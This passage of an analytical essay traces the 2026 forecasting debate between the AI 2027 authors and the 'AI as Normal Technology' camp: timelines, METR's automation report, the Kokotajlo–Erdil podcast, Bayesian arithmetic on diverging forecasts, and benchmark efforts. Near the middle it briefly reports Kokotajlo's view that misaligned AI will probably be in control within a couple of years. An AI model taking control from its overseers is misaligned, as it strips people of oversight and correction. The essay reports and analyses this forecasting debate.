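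Tadepalli (2026) raises the more damaging objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, although he had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. The METR report measures how far AI is automating AI research, and people who expect slow change usually accept that this automation could happen soon. They doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that matches top experts in everything else, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. The report does not address that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

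Kokotajlo and Narayanan reached this disagreement in their first conversation in 2024. The AI Futures Project's model does not resolve it, because the model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen his timelines "a bit." With their speed limit, Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that it would lengthen them a great deal.

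The size of the speed-up also favours neither side. A speed-up of 1.7 could be the limit set by the work people still do, or it could keep rising in an explosion.

The new dates are hard to reconcile with a joint statement that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues signed a year earlier, which predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The November 2026 update gives a near-equivalent of strong AGI up to a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and the chance of it arriving during 2028 would add to that.

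Kokotajlo might still be able to sign the joint statement on a technicality, because his dates assume no deliberate slowdown and the statement made no such assumption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he sees a 60% chance of strong AGI before 2029 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date. His overall estimate would then be 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%, so he could still agree that strong AGI will "probably not" arrive before 2029.

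### What the normal technology authors now grant

On the same day as that update, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a nonprofit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher, had not worked on the April 2025 essay or the joint statement.

They grant that advanced AI is a transformative technology, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They say that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change", and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

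The clearest change concerns AI's self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they didn't discuss it much. A year later, the first question on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards it. They want to measure it for different reasons than the other camp. Their model of progress is not the one behind most forecasts of explosive growth, and they would like early warning if they are wrong.

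They still hold the original essay's thesis that human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will set the pace at which society changes. They regard alignment as one defence among many and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They cite the July experiment in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced.

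The chasm is a more precise claim about where AI will struggle than anything in the 2025 essay, and it fits the year's events well, with mathematics on one side and ordinary office work on the other. It is also easier to prove wrong. If agents start to produce research that experts accept, Narayanan and Kapoor can't easily say that they expected it.

None of their four founding theses includes a probability. Narayanan's last public figure appears to be the 1% he gave in 2024, but someone could hold all four theses whether they thought the chance was 1% or 15%. Their tone has changed, but a reader can't tell whether their forecast has.

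The "missing quadrant" in the title comes from a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks to its effects. Kapoor and his co-authors put many AI executives in the corner for people who take only the potential seriously. They put some of the industry's strongest critics there too, because those critics concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities. They put people who defend existing institutions against AI in the opposite corner. STABL aims to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously.

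Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials but also want to ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance through computer simulation, and what stands in the way.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued against looking for a middle ground with *AI 2027*. The chart is consistent with that, because it plots two separate questions instead of a single line between the camps. But it isn't quite fair to Kokotajlo, if he is one of the critics they have in mind. His forecasts allow for slow experiments, scarce computing power and the time it takes to build factories. He may be wrong that AI will get through these bottlenecks quickly, but he doesn't ignore them.

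### Kokotajlo and Erdil, November 2026

Kokotajlo's most recent opponent in a long discussion was Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who doubts the *AI 2027* forecast for reasons of his own. Erdil is not one of the normal technology authors and did not sign the joint statement. Dwarkesh Patel published the conversation on his podcast on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He had expected a debate but found that they agreed much more than he had thought.

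Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, while Erdil said 10% to 20% over the next three years.

Erdil traced the difference to the *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, computing power stays fixed and the amount of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI systems use those resources more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better systems. The loop runs through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzles out, and the world gets roughly ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't rule this out, but he thinks the evidence is too thin to give it a high probability.

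Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could be 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. After that, he expects today's limitations, such as AI's need for far more examples than a person needs, to "melt away relatively quickly". The result would be AI that can learn flexibly from any kind of experience.

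Suppose he gives full automation an 80% chance before 2029 (an invented figure, but a plausible one given what he says about 2027). To reach 50% overall, he then has to give at least a 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 63% chance that the later steps, acceleration and the end of today's limitations, both happen before 2029 too. Tadepalli says METR's report provides no evidence for these later steps.

Kokotajlo also corrected Patel, who had introduced him as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. He said that misaligned AI will probably be in control in a couple of years unless the AI companies slow down substantially, but that this does not have to mean everyone is dead.

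Patel summarizes Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027. That is a little stronger than what Kokotajlo said at the start of the conversation, when he called only full automation of AI research more likely than not that year. The November update's range of 35% to 65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 also suggests close to even odds.

Erdil doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, and his median for full automation is 2040. Yet for 2027 he forecast AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and AI that can control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Both forecasts are bold and easy to check, and the first allows no exceptions. In April 2025 Narayanan told Cotra that he would count it as strong evidence against his own thesis if skills learned in games carried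 over to open-ended real tasks.

If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI development, a prediction to which Kokotajlo gave slightly better than even odds will have failed. That would be a mild failure, and he has already named 2028 and 2029 as alternatives. If the games and robots Erdil predicted arrive but the automated researcher doesn't, Erdil will look better than Kokotajlo, though one year's result should not count for much.

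They agree that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that either one makes the situation serious enough to need a sensible plan, which nobody has. They also agree that if making superintelligence go well may require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China now. They disagree about timing, since Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel's subtitle for the episode, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake," probably gives Erdil's reason.

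They also disagreed about how AI systems would treat people once the systems greatly outnumber and outthink them, and about whether it is reassuring that current models are mostly nice.

This conversation doesn't show that the two camps have converged, because Erdil doesn't speak for Narayanan and Kapoor. His median of 2040 for full automation is far from their forecast that people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. Their doubts also differ, since he questions whether a loop inside an AI company can run very far on fixed computing power, while they question what would follow outside the company if it did. His view is, however, a good example of the coherent middle position that Narayanan and Kapoor thought hard to find.

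### How the same news can push people apart

The distance between Kokotajlo and Narayanan could grow during a year in which both took AI's progress more seriously, even if they read the news in exactly the same way. This is possible because of the arithmetic of probability.

Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and 1%, the figures that Kokotajlo and Narayanan gave in 2024, and that both are forecasting the same event. They then see evidence that is three times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one (the three is invented), so each multiplies the odds by three. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, which is 75%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, which is about 3%. The gap between the forecasters grows from 49 points to 72.

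| How much likelier the evidence is in a fast world | Forecaster who began at 50% | Forecaster who began at 1% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 3 times | 75% | 3% | 72 |
| 10 times | 91% | 9% | 82 |
| 30 times | 97% | 23% | 74 |
| 99 times | 99% | 50% | 49 |

The gap between the two forecasters widens until the evidence is about ten times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one, then narrows. Moving the sceptic from 1% to 50% takes evidence that is 99 times as likely, or a little more than four independent pieces that are each three times as likely. By then the other forecaster is at 99%, so they are as far apart as when they started.

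Slow news has the opposite effect. Evidence three times as likely in a slow world as in a fast one would move the two probabilities to 25% and 0.3%, halving the gap. This may partly explain why agreement came more easily in November 2025, after Kokotajlo's median had shifted later by two years, than it would have a year later.

The gap in percentage points is also a poor measure of distance because the two forecasters' odds differ by the same factor, 99, in every row of the table. Kokotajlo's odds at 50% differ from Erdil's by a factor of 4 if Erdil is at 20%, and by a factor of 9 if he is at 10%. Patel was right that this is not a huge difference. One or two more years like 2026 might bring Erdil to even odds, though they could leave someone at 1% still very doubtful.

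The illustration assumes that both sides agree on the strength of the evidence, but they may not. For someone who accepts Tadepalli's argument, METR's report is hardly more likely in a world heading for superintelligence than in one where AI automates its own research and then levels off. Their factor would be close to one, so they would have little or no reason to change their view.

### An outside sceptic

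In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published on 22 November, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) considers how much a sceptic should concede after such a year. He describes a "superintelligence perspective", which holds that AI will soon automate most of AI research and speed it up, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He affectionately calls people who believe all this the "crazy AI people".

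Williams calls himself and Narayanan responsible sceptics. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss current AI as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities it plainly has or predict that progress is about to stop. Williams grants that the believers have the better record of forecasting what AI can do. He notes that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it got one.

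His scepticism starts from the point that crazy things rarely happen, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. But he thinks each part of the superintelligence perspective makes one claim about direction and another about speed and scale, and that the best sceptical arguments challenge only the second. They may show that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and the transformation more gradual, but not that AI is heading somewhere else. He knows of no decisive sceptical argument. He concludes that sceptics have to allow that the believers might be right, and that this possibility should strongly influence what societies decide.

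This is a useful separation, and it may be enough for policy, since a country should probably prepare for a 10% chance of something this large. But it settles less between the two camps than the title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor already accepted in the joint statement that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, so the main dispute has always been about speed rather than direction. A forecast that got the direction right but the timing wrong by forty years would be a bad one.

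### The metrics that never came

The two sides wanted measures that could tell a future like *AI 2027* from one like *AI as Normal Technology* before either arrived, and wrote in their joint statement that they were "continuing to collaborate on the creation of such metrics." Nearly thirteen months later, they appear to have published no joint metrics, and each side has built its own.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Grouping the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, which were less flattering to their scenario. They later raised their estimate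 to about 75%.

In August, AI's speed-up of software research was the measure on which reality lagged badly behind the scenario, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. In November, the group found reality five months ahead of the scenario on the closely related measure from METR's report. Either things changed very suddenly or nobody can measure this speed-up well yet, and probably both are true.

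The scorecard also measures progress against only one forecast, *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor have published no numbers for 2026 or 2027 to compare with the same data, so progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* may or may not count against their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own project is CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, presents it as a way to test AI regularly on long, messy, real-world tasks. In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The accompanying research paper, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), has 18 authors. They include Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report on the July 2025 workshop, but not Carlini, who drafted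 the joint statement, or anyone who wrote *AI 2027*.

CRUX may still help test the camps' forecasts. STABL plans to keep running its test of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, with newer models and better supporting software each time. A superhuman AI researcher should pass easily, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast implies that the expert reviewers should stop rejecting the agents' papers by the end of 2027, unless someone slows AI down.
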